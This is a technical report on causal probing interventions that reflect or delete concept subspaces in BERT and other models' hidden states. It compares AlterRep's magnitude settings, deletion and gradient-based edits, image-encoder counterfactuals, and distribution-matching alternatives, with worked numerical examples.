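Both teams used eight directions and the same magnitude for their main results, so these settings can't explain why the effect was much larger for subject number than for the clause boundary.

At α = 1, targeted reflection does not change a hidden state whose coordinates are all on the wanted side already. The "outside" edit therefore had little to change in most of the test sentences, because their gaps already encoded "outside". Only an α above 1 can strengthen a correct encoding, while an α below 1 weakens the concept whichever value the researcher wants.

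### Sweeps for the clause boundary

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the BERT-base experiment with a range of magnitudes. The "inside" edit still increased errors in sentences with attractors, and the "outside" edit still reduced errors in sentences that BERT initially got wrong.

The "inside" edit also began to cause errors in the control sentences at α = 6, and caused more at α = 8. The boundary of a relative clause should not matter in these sentences, which include *The officer MASK nice* and *The bankers knew the officer MASK nice*. Errors increased much less than in sentences with relative clauses. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that such a large edit may take the hidden state too far from those the network normally computes.

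At α = 8, then, some of the errors in the attractor sentences are probably unrelated to the clause boundary. Subtracting the increase in errors in the control sentences would not fully correct for this, because attractor sentences are harder and the same damage could cause more errors in them.

The number of directions made little difference to the pattern either, and in layers 1 to 12 the edits did not affect control sentences at any m. But in layer 0, the starting word vectors, editing with 32 or 64 directions changed the choice of verb in control sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues suspect that these larger subspaces contain spurious information, but they did not investigate what it was.

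At layer 0, the vector at the gap depends only on the MASK placeholder and its position in the sentence, so the spurious information can't have been about whether the gap was inside a clause. Position is one candidate. In the training templates, the relative clause comes right after the first noun, so a probe can partly predict the label from a word's position. Reversing position information might then make it harder for BERT to work out which noun the verb belongs to.

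### Sweeps for subject number

Hao and Linzen tested nine combinations of magnitude (1, 2 or 4 on AlterRep's scale) and number of directions (2, 4 or 8). They present the results only as graphs. All nine combinations gave the same general pattern, and the effect grew with both magnitude and number of directions.

Their main results use the largest value of each setting. The effect increased steadily with both settings, so picking the best of nine results is unlikely to have exaggerated it much. The bigger uncertainty is whether the effect had levelled off. A larger edit might have lowered accuracy below the 15.4% they report for layer 8, or started to cause general damage.

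The growth with m may occur because eight directions capture more of BERT's encoding of number than two do, or because reflecting eight directions moves the hidden state further. Comparing reflections across random subspaces of two, four and eight directions would help separate these explanations.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* varied α for subject number in the last layers of BERT and Pythia-160M. A larger α generally increased completeness, as measured by separately trained probes, but lowered selectivity because the edit also changed the probes' predictions about another noun. Deleting more directions produced the same trade-off. In BERT, deletion achieved the best balance with 8 directions for INLP and 33 for RLACE. The INLP figure matches the m = 8 used in the two reflection studies, but the best number for deletion may not be the best for reflection.

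### An unexplained best value of 0.1

A preprint of the same paper reports that AlterRep worked best in BERT's last layer at α = 0.1, a fortieth of the value in the two main studies. On AlterRep's scale, this would be almost the same as deletion, since a coordinate of 3 would become −0.3, barely across the boundary. Yet the preprint reports a completeness of 1.0000 for this edit, so the probes gave the intended number a probability of almost 1 every time.

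The deletion results make a true magnitude of 0.1 hard to believe. Deletion is complete if the probes give singular and plural equal probability. INLP's best completeness was only 0.33, which means the probes still gave one of the two a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep used the same INLP classifiers. If both edits used the same directions, a reflection at α = 0.1 would differ from deletion by only a tenth of the original component. That is unlikely to make the probes give nearly all the probability to the opposite number.

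The preprint's formula is one possible explanation. AlterRep adds up terms of the form (w·h)w, which point along the probe directions, but the preprint has (w·h)h, which points along the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state is (−3, −1, 2), where negative values in the first two coordinates mean "singular". At α = 0.1, the plural version should be (0.3, 0.1, 2). The printed formula gives (−1.2, −0.4, 2.8), which is still singular and changes the nullspace component from 2 to 2.8.

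No positive α would fix this, because the printed formula never changes a coordinate's sign when it creates the plural version. About 70% of the test sentences had singular subjects, so the edit would have failed on most of them. Completeness could not then have been 1.0000, so the formula is probably a misprint of what the researchers' code computed.

A more plausible explanation is that the code did not scale the probes' weight vectors to length one. If w has length L, then (w·h)w is L² times as large as it would be if w were scaled to length one. A length of about 6.3 would turn a nominal α of 0.1 into an effective magnitude of 4. The preprint's description of probe training does not mention normalising the weights.

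Training the probes by minimising cross-entropy could easily produce long weight vectors. If a linear probe separates two groups perfectly, scaling up its weight vector always lowers the cross-entropy, so the final length depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. If the length also differs between probes, the same nominal α would give each direction a different effective magnitude.

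The conclusions of *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* about linear edits also changed. The February 2025 preprint found them more reliable than nonlinear edits in later layers, but the published version (December 2025) found nonlinear edits almost always more reliable. Scaling may have contributed to this change, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The value of 0.1 cannot be compared with the 4 in the two main studies until someone checks the code behind the scores. The trade-off between completeness and selectivity is less uncertain, because a larger nominal α still means a larger edit.

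### How much longer the vector becomes

The nullspace component and the concept component are perpendicular, so the squared length of a hidden state is the sum of their squared lengths. Suppose the vector has length 1 and the concept component has length 0.2. The squared lengths are then 0.04 for the concept and 0.96 for everything else. Reflection multiplies the concept component by α, so the new length is:

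√(0.96 + 0.04α²)

At α = 1 the length is still 1. At α = 4 it is √1.6, or about 1.26, and at α = 8 it is √3.52, or about 1.88. In general, if the concept component makes up a share r of the original length, the edit multiplies the length by √(1 + (α² − 1)r²). This formula applies to both targeted and full reflection, since they differ only in the signs of the coordinates.

The number of directions affects the reflected vector's length through r. For 8 random directions in BERT-base, r is about 0.10, and reflection at α = 4 lengthens the vector by about 8%. For 64 directions, r is about 0.29, and the same α lengthens it by 50%. An α that is safe with few directions may therefore be too large with many.

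### What layer normalisation does to a long vector

Every BERT layer ends with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's 768 coordinates from each coordinate and divides the results by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Hidden states from the same layer therefore normally have similar lengths, so a vector 88% longer than the others is unusual.

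In BERT, the edited vector enters the next layer's attention mechanism without being normalised first. Attention computes an update from all the tokens, and BERT adds this update to the edited vector, then normalises the sum. If the edited vector is much longer than usual, the update makes up a smaller share of the sum, so the vector at the gap may receive less information from the other words. Models such as GPT-2 normalise a vector before attention but add the update to the unnormalised vector, so a longer vector can outweigh the updates there too.

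Normalisation also shrinks the components that the edit did not change. The table continues the example with a concept share of 20%. It assumes that a later step scales the vector back to its original length of 1, and it leaves out the update and the learned factors.

| α | Length after the edit | Concept component after rescaling | Everything else after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.00 |
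| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 1.55 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

Doubling α from 4 to 8 increases the concept component by about a third, from 0.63 to 0.85, while the rest of the representation shrinks from 0.77 to 0.52, about half its original strength. This could explain why BERT's predictions on the control sentences in the relative-clause study began to get worse at α = 6 and α = 8. To choose between *is* and *are* in *The officer MASK nice*, BERT needs the subject's number, and a large reflection of the clause boundary weakens any information about number at the masked position. Because the 20% share is only an illustration, we can't use the table to predict the α at which the damage should start.

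### Reflecting without changing the length

Setting α = 1 keeps the representation's length fixed if the boundary passes through the origin. Householder Pseudo-Rotation, described earlier, preserves length this way.

A stronger edit can't keep both the vector's length and its nullspace component unchanged. If both stay the same, the concept component must also keep its length. With one direction, this leaves only two possible vectors, the original and its mirror image. With several directions, the concept component can turn within its subspace but can't grow.

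To make a stronger edit at a fixed length, a researcher can reflect with α = 4 and then scale the vector back. Scaling doesn't change the sign of any coordinate, so the probes' predictions stay the same. In the example above, the concept component becomes 0.63 and everything else shrinks to 0.77, as in the table.

With one direction, this is equivalent to rotating the hidden state towards the wanted side. In this example, the mirror image is 23 degrees from the original, and the rescaled version at α = 4 is 51 degrees away. An angle is easier to compare across layers than α because its meaning doesn't depend on the original size of the concept component. But rotation still loses information, because it keeps the vector's length normal by weakening everything outside the concept subspace.

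### Using the data to set the distance

Another option is to choose where the hidden state should land. Suppose that along one direction, singular subjects have an average coordinate of 5 and plural subjects an average of −3, and that most subjects lie within 2 units of their group's average. Five ways of making a singular subject with a coordinate of 5.5 plural give very different results:

| Edit | New coordinate | Distance from the plural average |
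|---|---|---|
| Reflection through zero, α = 1 | −5.5 | 2.5 |
| Reflection through zero, α = 4 | −22 | 19 |
| Reflection about the midpoint of the averages | −3.5 | 0.5 |
| Moving to the plural average | −3 | 0 |
| Shifting by the difference between the averages | −2.5 | 0.5 |

The reflection at α = 4 lands far beyond any normal plural subject. Setting every edited subject's coordinate to the plural average gives a typical value but erases any other information along that direction. Shifting each coordinate by the difference between the singular and plural averages preserves the differences between subjects. Reflecting about the midpoint of the two averages preserves the size of those differences but reverses the subjects' order along the direction. Both the shift and the midpoint reflection give the edited subjects the same average coordinate as real plural subjects, although the spread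 may differ.

These edits also change the hidden state less along directions that carry little information about the concept, such as those that INLP finds in later rounds. Suppose the two classes average 0.2 and −0.2 along a later direction, but individual coordinates often reach 4. Reflection at α = 4 would move a coordinate of 4 to −16, a distance of 20, while a shift would move it by only 0.4, the difference between the averages. The choice of m therefore matters less with shifts, because including unnecessary directions hardly changes the hidden state.

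The drawback is that a realistic distance may be too short to outweigh traces of the original value elsewhere in the hidden state. A larger reflection could outweigh them, but would show only that the network responds to an exaggerated signal along those directions. The researcher could instead make each reflection just large enough to reverse the verb, as in Schiffman's test on generated text. The required size could then serve as evidence.

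### Choosing a magnitude

No published rule gives the right α for a new model or concept. The results above suggest the following procedure:

1. Scale every probe direction to length one and centre the hidden states before training, so that α has the same meaning along every direction.
2. Choose the settings on a separate set of sentences. Test α = 0 and α = 1 as well as larger values such as 2, 4 and 8.
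3. At each value, measure the effect on the target sentences and on control sentences where the concept should not matter. Record the summed probability of both verb forms too, since the error probability alone can hide general damage.
4. Repeat the test with random subspaces, first at the same α and then with an α that moves the hidden states equally far. In the 20% example, full reflection at α = 4 moves a hidden state by its own length. Eight random directions would need an α of about 8.8 to do the same.
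5. Choose an α below the point where the control sentences start to change, and run the final experiment on new sentences.
6. Publish the results for every α, along with how much each one lengthened the hidden states.

The same procedure works for m, but the researcher should vary both settings together because increasing either one usually makes the edit larger.

Results across the full range of α are more informative than the best result alone. If outputs change for the target sentences at α = 1 but not for the control sentences, the network responds to the concept at roughly its normal strength. If the target outputs change only at α = 4 and the control outputs remain stable, this is good evidence that the network can use those directions but weaker evidence that it normally relies on them. If both sets of outputs start to change at the same α, general damage is the simplest explanation.

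## Reflection compared with deletion and gradient-based edits

Reversing subject number in BERT's final layer appears far more successful than deleting it when the results are measured with separately trained probes. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies, Rastogi and Hockenmaier scored AlterRep, the reflection method, at 0.83 out of 1 and deletion with the same classifiers at 0.46. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring, which penalizes a deletion for any remaining trace of the original number but lets a reflection offset such traces by pushing the representation further toward the opposite number. In the first nine layers, gradient-based edits using a nonlinear probe scored higher than AlterRep.

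### Sentences, edits and judges

Canby and colleagues used more than a million Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues' 2016 collection, so their results don't depend on templates. In a sentence such as *The boy with the keys MASK the door*, BERT has to predict either *locks* or *lock*. The edit targets the number of the subject, *boy*, and should leave the number of *keys*, the noun just before the gap, unchanged.

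The researchers used 40% of the sentences to train the probes that define the edits, another 40% to train the judging probes, and the remaining 20% for testing. In ordinary text, the grammatical numbers of the two nouns are correlated, so a probe for one noun's number can partly rely on the other's. They removed this correlation from the judging probes' training data but left it in the data for the edits, because a researcher can't always control for it in realistic settings. The most accurate judging probes were small neural networks. In the final layer, they were right about the subject's number 99.4% of the time and the bystander's 88.4%.

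The study compares AlterRep with deletion by INLP, deletion by RLACE and three gradient-based edits, all applied to the hidden state at the gap. A gradient-based edit uses a small neural network trained as a probe. It computes which change to each number in the hidden state would most quickly make the probe predict the wanted value, then shifts each number accordingly, by no more than a set limit.

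### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

For a reversal, completeness is the probability that the judge gives to the wanted value, as in Khorasani and colleagues' tests. A perfect deletion would leave the judge undecided. If the judge gives "plural" a probability of p after a deletion, then:

completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

Selectivity compares the judge's probabilities for the bystander before and after the edit. If q is the probability that the bystander is plural, then:

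selectivity = 1 − |q after − q before| / (largest change possible)

Suppose an edit is meant to make *boy* plural, and the judge's probability for "plural" is then 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. If the probability of *keys* being plural also falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has changed by 0.2. The largest possible change was 0.8, from 0.8 to zero, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which here is 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 0.82. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number when the two are far apart. An edit that did nothing would have a selectivity of 1 and a completeness near zero, so its reliability would be near zero, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5.

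### Scores in the final layer

The table gives each method's scores at the setting with the highest reliability. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are the three gradient-based edits.

| Edit | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Reversal | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Reversal | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
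| INLP | Deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep beat deletion only because its edits were more complete, since both deletion methods disturbed the bystander slightly less. The gradient-based edits were fairly complete but disturbed the bystander much more, perhaps because they can change all 768 numbers in the representation instead of a few directions.

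The researchers also fed the edited vectors into BERT's output step. Without an edit, BERT preferred the correct verb in 98.6% of the test sentences. AlterRep brought this figure close to zero at most magnitudes. The gradient-based edits could do so only when they moved the hidden state further than their most reliable setting allowed.

Canby and colleagues found that more reliable edits generally lowered accuracy more, and they take this as support for their measure. But the comparison favours reversal, the kind of edit AlterRep makes. A perfect deletion would lower accuracy by only about 49 points, to the level of guessing, while a perfect reversal would lower it by about 97. AlterRep should therefore cause the larger drop even if deletion worked equally well.

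### Why the same classifiers score so differently

AlterRep and INLP deletion used the same classifiers, but AlterRep's completeness was 1.00 and INLP deletion's was 0.33. Canby and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from deletion itself. If an edit changes *boy* from singular to plural, the new hidden state should resemble one from a real sentence with *boys*. But no English sentence has a subject like *boy* with its number removed. The judges were not trained on such hidden states, so their predictions for them may mean little. A 2024 workshop version of the study, *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, refers to this problem in its subtitle as "the Plight of Nullifying Interventions".

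A simpler explanation is that a judge's confidence increases the further an edit pushes the hidden state. Suppose a linear judge adds up evidence for "singular" and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. In a made-up example, the concept subspace contributes 4 to the total, and traces of grammatical number in the nullspace contribute another 1.6, which remains after every edit.

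| Edit | Total evidence for "singular" | Probability of "plural" | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Reflection, α = 1 | −2.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Reflection, α = 2 | −6.4 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Reflection, α = 4 | −14.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The deletion scores 0.34, about the same as INLP did in the study. Reflection at α = 4 scores a perfect 1, although it removes no more of the original value from the nullspace than the deletion did. A reflection only has to move the representation far enough, so the researcher can compensate for leftover traces by making it stronger, which isn't possible with a deletion because it has to land on one exact point.

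AlterRep appears to have overshot, based on the published numbers. The judge misclassified the subject's number in 0.6% of unedited cases and must have given the correct value a probability below 0.5 in each, so its average probability for the correct value was at most 0.997. After AlterRep's edits, its average probability for the wanted value was 1.0000 to four decimal places. If both figures come from similar sentences, the judge classified edited hidden states as singular or plural with higher average confidence than unedited ones.

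Selectivity partly limits overshooting, because a longer push can also change what the judge predicts about the bystander. But the bystander is only one of many things a hidden state encodes, and about 83% of the sentences don't have one. An edit could destroy BERT's information about which verb fits the sentence without lowering its score.

An imbalance in the data may also have lowered deletion's score. In both the judges' training sentences and the test sentences, 70% of subjects were singular. If a judge gave "singular" a probability of 0.7 whenever it had no evidence, even a perfect deletion would have a completeness of only 0.6. Canby and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect this of a judge that never trained on edited hidden states. But a judge could still have learned a constant bias towards "singular", which would matter most when an edit removes the other evidence.

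Some of the information that deletion left behind may be nonlinear. INLP and RLACE had higher completeness and lower selectivity with linear probes as judges than with nonlinear ones. This result is consistent with earlier findings that a neural network can recover a concept after linear erasure. Nonlinear judges may also respond more erratically to unfamiliar vectors, which could contribute to the difference.

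Two more measurements would help separate these explanations. If AlterRep kept most of its lead at α = 1, with every probe direction scaled to length one, overshooting would explain little of that lead. New judges trained on the deleted hidden states could show how much information about number remained. The study also left out mean projection and LEACE, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found to be more targeted than INLP. So its scores for INLP and RLACE are not an upper limit for deletion in general.

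### Earlier layers and other models

In the preprint, all three gradient-based edits were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two deletion methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. The best result in any layer came from PGD and FGSM in layer 4.

Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode information for this task nonlinearly in early and middle layers and more linearly towards the end. This would make sense, since the output step is close to linear and needs the information in that form. But they made all their edits at the gap, so the result applies only there. Hao and Linzen nearly reversed BERT's verb choices from layer 8 with a linear edit that also changed the subject's hidden state. Number could be encoded linearly at the subject but be harder to read linearly at the gap.

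A gradient-based edit could also fool the judge without changing anything BERT uses. Tiny changes to an image can alter a classifier's prediction although the image looks the same, and changes made to fool one classifier often fool another. Both the judges and the probes behind the gradient-based edits were small neural networks, so the same could happen here. Linear judges ranked the methods in the same order in every layer, which makes this less likely. However, the researchers checked the edits against BERT's verb predictions only in the final layer. For layers 1 to 9, where the gradient-based edits led, the evidence comes entirely from probes.

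The version published in December 2025 added GPT-2 and three Pythia models (160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and found nonlinear edits almost always more reliable. BERT's last layers, where AlterRep leads, may be an exception, but that lead is not a general result. The study still covers only subject-verb agreement and two properties with two values each. Its scoring method would work with more properties, and including more bystander properties would better show what each edit damages.

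Despite its lower reliability score, reflection can work in models that generate text from left to right. Schiffman's reflections reversed the verb preference in six of them. The two sets of results are compatible because Schiffman's experiment measured the models' own output and didn't compare reflection with gradient-based edits or check what else the reflection changed.

### Reflecting the representation of an image

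Reflection also works on image encoders, which convert a picture into a vector. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) edit this vector and then use an image generator to turn it back into a picture. A person can then see what the edit changed, which is impossible with a hidden state in BERT.

One method starts with a set of directions in the encoder's space. If labels are available, it rotates the axes to match known features as closely as possible. Otherwise it uses the directions along which the vectors vary most. It then edits one direction at a time, in one of two ways.

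*Component reflection* reverses the sign of the coordinate along one direction v. The directions are perpendicular and have length one, so this produces an exact mirror image, the same as full reflection with m = 1 and α = 1. Bender and Morik used it to inspect what each direction represents but report no scores for it.

*Boundary inversion* aims to change a particular classifier's decision. They train a linear probe with weights w to imitate the classifier, then move the vector h along v until the probe's output has the opposite sign and the same size:

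h′ = h − 2 (w·h / w·v) v

This is a reflection in a looser sense. Applying it twice restores the original, and points on the boundary stay where they are, but h moves along v instead of at right angles to the boundary. In the example from the start of this report, w = (0.6, 0.8), h = (2, 1) and w·h = 2. The ordinary mirror image is (−0.4, −2.2), 4 units from h. Moving along v = (1, 0) gives about (−4.67, 1), 6.67 units from h. The probe outputs −2 for both. The step grows as v gets closer to parallel to the boundary, and if w·v were 0.1, it would be 40 units long. Bender and Morik suspect that some of their edits took the vector outside the range that the image generator could handle.

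The experiments test whether adding edited pictures to the training data can help repair a classifier that has learned a shortcut. In one task, the classifier has to judge the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness predicts the answer in 98% of the training pictures. In the other, it has to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, and gender predicts the answer just as often. If an edit changed only the shortcut, such as the background, the picture keeps its original label, so the classifier learns to ignore the shortcut.

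The table compares boundary inversion with whichever of three slower methods, SCE, DiME and ACE, had the highest flip rate in each test. The slower methods take many gradient steps to find each edited picture. The flip rate is the share of edited pictures that change the decisions of both the classifier and a second one trained from scratch to imitate it. Requiring both decisions to change filters out edits that work only because of one network's quirks. The gain is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that the repair closes, with accuracy averaged over all combinations of label and shortcut.

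| Task | Classifier | Method | Flip rate | Gain | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Separate network | Boundary inversion | 17.5% | 82.6% | 64 |
| Square | Separate network | SCE | 36.0% | 88.8% | 0.02 |
| Square | Linear probe on the encoder | Boundary inversion | 22.5% | 70.4% | 64 |
| Square | Linear probe on the encoder | DiME | 6.0% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Blond hair | Separate network | Boundary inversion | 42.0% | 20.4% | 12 |
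| Blond hair | Separate network | SCE | 92.0% | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| Blond hair | Linear probe on the encoder | Boundary inversion | 49.0% | 38.5% | 12 |
| Blond hair | Linear probe on the encoder | ACE | 11.5% | 31.5% | 0.01 |

Boundary inversion was up to 3,200 times faster than SCE because each edit only requires applying one formula and running the image generator once. SCE changed more decisions and led to slightly better repairs of separate networks, but it can't be used for linear probes on the encoder.

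The flip rates also show that a guarantee about one probe may not extend to the rest of the system. Boundary inversion always reverses the output of the probe that defines the boundary, but fewer than half of the pictures changed the decisions of both classifiers. Some of the effect may be lost because the probe only approximates the classifier, and some because the generator loses detail.

### A later version without reflection

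In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026), Bender, Kunz and colleagues replaced reflection with an edit that moves the coordinate to the highest or lowest value observed in a set of validation pictures. They explain that any fixed multiplier is too weak for some pictures and pushes others outside the range of the data. In their test on faces, deletion and weaker edits barely changed the picture, while multipliers equivalent to α = 4 or more produced unrealistic pictures. The limit may be quite different in a language model, but the test supports using the data to choose how far to move the coordinate.

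With the new edit, the flip rate for separate networks rose to 82% on the square task and 59% on blond hair. The increase can't all be attributed to the new edit, because the researchers also improved how they convert pictures to and from vectors and counted the better of two attempts for each picture.

They also found that a probe can greatly overestimate an edit's effect. The researchers looked for directions that affected a classifier's decision between fireboats and lifeboats. Along one direction, 309 edits crossed the boundary of the probe that imitated the classifier, but only 4 of them both changed the classifier's decision on the finished picture and moved the intended coordinate the right way. For the direction that represented a jet of water, which the researchers had planted as a shortcut, the figures were 444 and 92. Ranking directions by the probe's output alone would have put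 the direction with only 4 successful edits in second place.

Both image studies compare their repair with projection, which deletes the shortcut's direction from the encoder's vectors and retrains the linear probe. The table gives the gains, which for January were calculated from accuracies.

| Version | Edit used to make the pictures | Task | Gain from edited pictures | Gain from projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
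| January 2026 | Boundary inversion | Square | 71% | 53% |
| January 2026 | Boundary inversion | Blond hair | 38% | 26% |
| October 2026 | Move to the edge of the range | Square | 85% | 53% |
| October 2026 | Move to the edge of the range | Blond hair | 71% | 23% |

Edited pictures led to the better repair every time, but these results don't directly compare reflection with deletion, because only the January edits were reflections, and even those were oblique. The October figures come from a single run, and that repair had extra help from a classifier trained without the shortcut, which selected the pictures to keep.

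The two repairs differ in more than the edit. Bender and colleagues explain that an encoder stores the same feature along several directions, so deleting one leaves copies that the probe can still use. An edited picture goes through the encoder again, which updates all the copies together. AlterRep doesn't re-encode its edited vectors, so any copies in the nullspace keep their original value. To compare the edits fairly, a researcher could delete the direction, generate pictures from the resulting vectors, and retrain the classifier on those pictures.

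## Whether a mirrored vector is a true counterfactual

Reversing the subject's number in *The boy with the keys* should give the hidden state that BERT would compute for *The boys with the keys*. Reflection is unlikely to do this exactly, even at α = 1, because it turns one group's hidden states into the other's only if the two groups are mirror images. The concept subspace may also include features that only correlate with the concept. An inexact edit can still provide good evidence about what a network uses if it has a specific effect that damaging the hidden state or changing a correlated feature would not produce.

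### When two groups are mirror images

Suppose singular subjects have an average hidden state μ₁ and plural subjects μ₂, with the midpoint c between them. Each group also has a covariance matrix, Σ₁ or Σ₂, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Full reflection about the midpoint at α = 1 is:

h′ = c + R(h − c)

The matrix R reverses the component in the concept subspace and keeps the rest. Applied to every singular subject, the edit gives hidden states with the average c + R(μ₁ − c) and the covariance RΣ₁R. To match the plural subjects, they must meet two conditions:

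c + R(μ₁ − c) = μ₂

RΣ₁R = Σ₂

The condition on the averages holds only if the whole difference between them lies in the concept subspace. Including the direction from one average to the other in the subspace guarantees this. A probe's direction alone may miss part of the difference, as it did for the four invented points in the earlier explanation of INLP.

The covariance condition is harder to meet. The two groups must have the same covariance within the concept subspace and within the nullspace. Any covariance between a concept coordinate and a nullspace coordinate must have opposite signs in the two groups, because reflection flips only one of them. If a nullspace feature rises with the concept coordinate among singular subjects, it must fall as that coordinate rises among plural ones, and there is usually no reason to expect that.

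The two conditions are sufficient if both groups follow a normal distribution, which depends only on its average and covariance. Otherwise the rest of the distribution's shape has to be mirrored too. Targeted reflection also puts every coordinate on the wanted side, whereas a real group includes some on the wrong side because probes misclassify some real hidden states.

In an invented example with two coordinates, the first encodes number and the second encodes another feature. Singular subjects average (2, 0) and plural subjects average (−2, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.6. Reflecting the singular vectors moves their average to the plural average but changes the correlation to −0.6.

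A singular subject at (3, 1) is above its group's average on both coordinates, which is common when the coordinates are positively correlated. Reflection sends it to (−3, 1), which is below the plural average on the first coordinate and above it on the second. If the groups are normal, 54% of singular subjects are at least as unusual as (3, 1), but only 8% of plural subjects are at least as unusual as (−3, 1). Reflection preserves the vector's length, so checking the length would not reveal that the result is unusual.

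### Matching the averages and covariances

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, fit the edit to the data instead of assuming a mirror image. They look for the affine edit, a matrix multiplication followed by a shift, that gives one group the other's average while moving its hidden states as little as possible. The solution is the shift described earlier, which adds μ₂ − μ₁ to every hidden state. If the edited group must also have the other's covariance, the solution is:

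h′ = W(h − μ₁) + μ₂

W = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

The power 1/2 means a matrix square root, and −1/2 means its inverse. In the example, both groups have the same covariance Σ, so the expression in brackets is Σ² and its square root is Σ. W is therefore the identity matrix, and the edit only shifts vectors by (−4, 0). It sends (3, 1) to (−1, 1) and preserves the correlation of 0.6.

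However, matching the distributions does not establish that an edit gives the right counterfactual for an individual hidden state. Suppose plural subjects had a correlation of −0.6, so that reflection met both conditions. The formula would send (3, 1) to (−1.5, 0.5), while reflection would still send it to (−3, 1). Both edits would turn the singular distribution into the plural one, but they would move this subject to different points, and only the formula would change its second feature.

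Singh and colleagues tested their edits on web biographies by moving men's vectors towards women's. For each profession, they compared how often a classifier correctly identified the profession of men and of women. The typical gap for BERT-base fell from 0.155 to 0.141 with the plain shift and to 0.093 with covariance matching, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points. The two edits worked about equally well in a test on tweets in two dialects. These experiments show that covariance can matter, but they did not include reflection, so they don't measure how much worse it does by ignoring covariance.

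Covariance matching also needs more data because it estimates more numbers. A covariance matrix for BERT-base contains 295,296 distinct numbers, while eight INLP directions contain 6,144. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a toy experiment by Krasheninnikov and Krueger, in which edits with more parameters could achieve better results but required more examples.

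### What the edit should hold constant

A counterfactual sometimes needs to be a vector that the model would not produce on its own. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical language model that uses the verb *walk* only in the plural and *go* only in the singular. Changing a vector for singular *go* to match the distribution of plural vectors would change both the number and the verb, from *go* to *walk*. To isolate the effect of number, a researcher has to combine *go* with the plural, which the model never does. Randomised trials break correlations for the same reason, by assigning treatments independently of patients' other characteristics.

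Guerner and colleagues keep the nullspace component of the original hidden state h and add the concept component of a real hidden state g that has the wanted value:

h′ = Ph + (I − P)g

They then average the model's predictions over many choices of g. In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate would come from a randomly chosen plural subject. Its values would have the right average and spread but would not correlate with the second coordinate. The combination may be unusual, but the concept component is always one that the model has produced.

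They tested this on English verb number in GPT-2 Large and Llama 2, using a single direction from LEACE. By their measure, removing the direction eliminated 78% of the information about number in GPT-2 Large and 76% in Llama 2, while the concept component alone carried only 52% and 55% of it. Even so, after the edit, both models preferred the intended verb form almost as often as they had preferred the correct form before. A subspace can therefore control the output without containing everything the model encodes about the concept.

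The same method failed for grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2, where the model chose the intended form after the edit less often than it chose the correct form after deletion. Guerner and colleagues attribute this to the French model's smaller size and more limited training data.

### Finding the counterfactual for one hidden state

*Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) also keeps the nullspace component, but uses it to predict the new concept component with a linear regression fitted to real examples that have the wanted value. In the example, the regression for plural subjects predicts a first coordinate of −2 plus 0.6 times the second, so (3, 1) and (1, 1) both become (−1.4, 1), because the regression doesn't use the original first coordinate.

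The table shows what each method would do to the singular subjects in the example.

| Method | New version of (3, 1) | Average first coordinate | Its standard deviation | Correlation with the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, α = 1 | (−3, 1) | −2 | 1 | −0.6 |
| Reflection, α = 4 | (−12, 1) | −8 | 4 | −0.6 |
| Singh and colleagues | (−1, 1) | −2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Guerner and colleagues | (−2, 1) on average | −2 | 1 | 0 |
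| Lemberger and Saillenfest | (−1.4, 1) | −2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Real plural subjects, for comparison | | −2 | 1 | 0.6 |

Lemberger and Saillenfest justify the regression with Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which computes a counterfactual in three steps: infer the random influences behind the observed case, change the variable of interest, and recompute the outcome with the same influences. Lemberger and Saillenfest assume that singular and plural versions have separate random influences. Observing the singular version then gives no information about the plural version's random influences, and the regression gives the average outcome.

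The regression for singular subjects predicts 2.6 for a subject whose second coordinate is 1, so (3, 1) is 0.4 above the prediction. If the two versions shared their random influences, the plural version would also be 0.4 above its prediction of −1.4, at (−1, 1), the same point the plain shift gives. Lemberger and Saillenfest reject this assumption because it would impose a fixed geometric relationship between a vector and its counterfactual, with "no justification whatsoever in any text generation mechanism".

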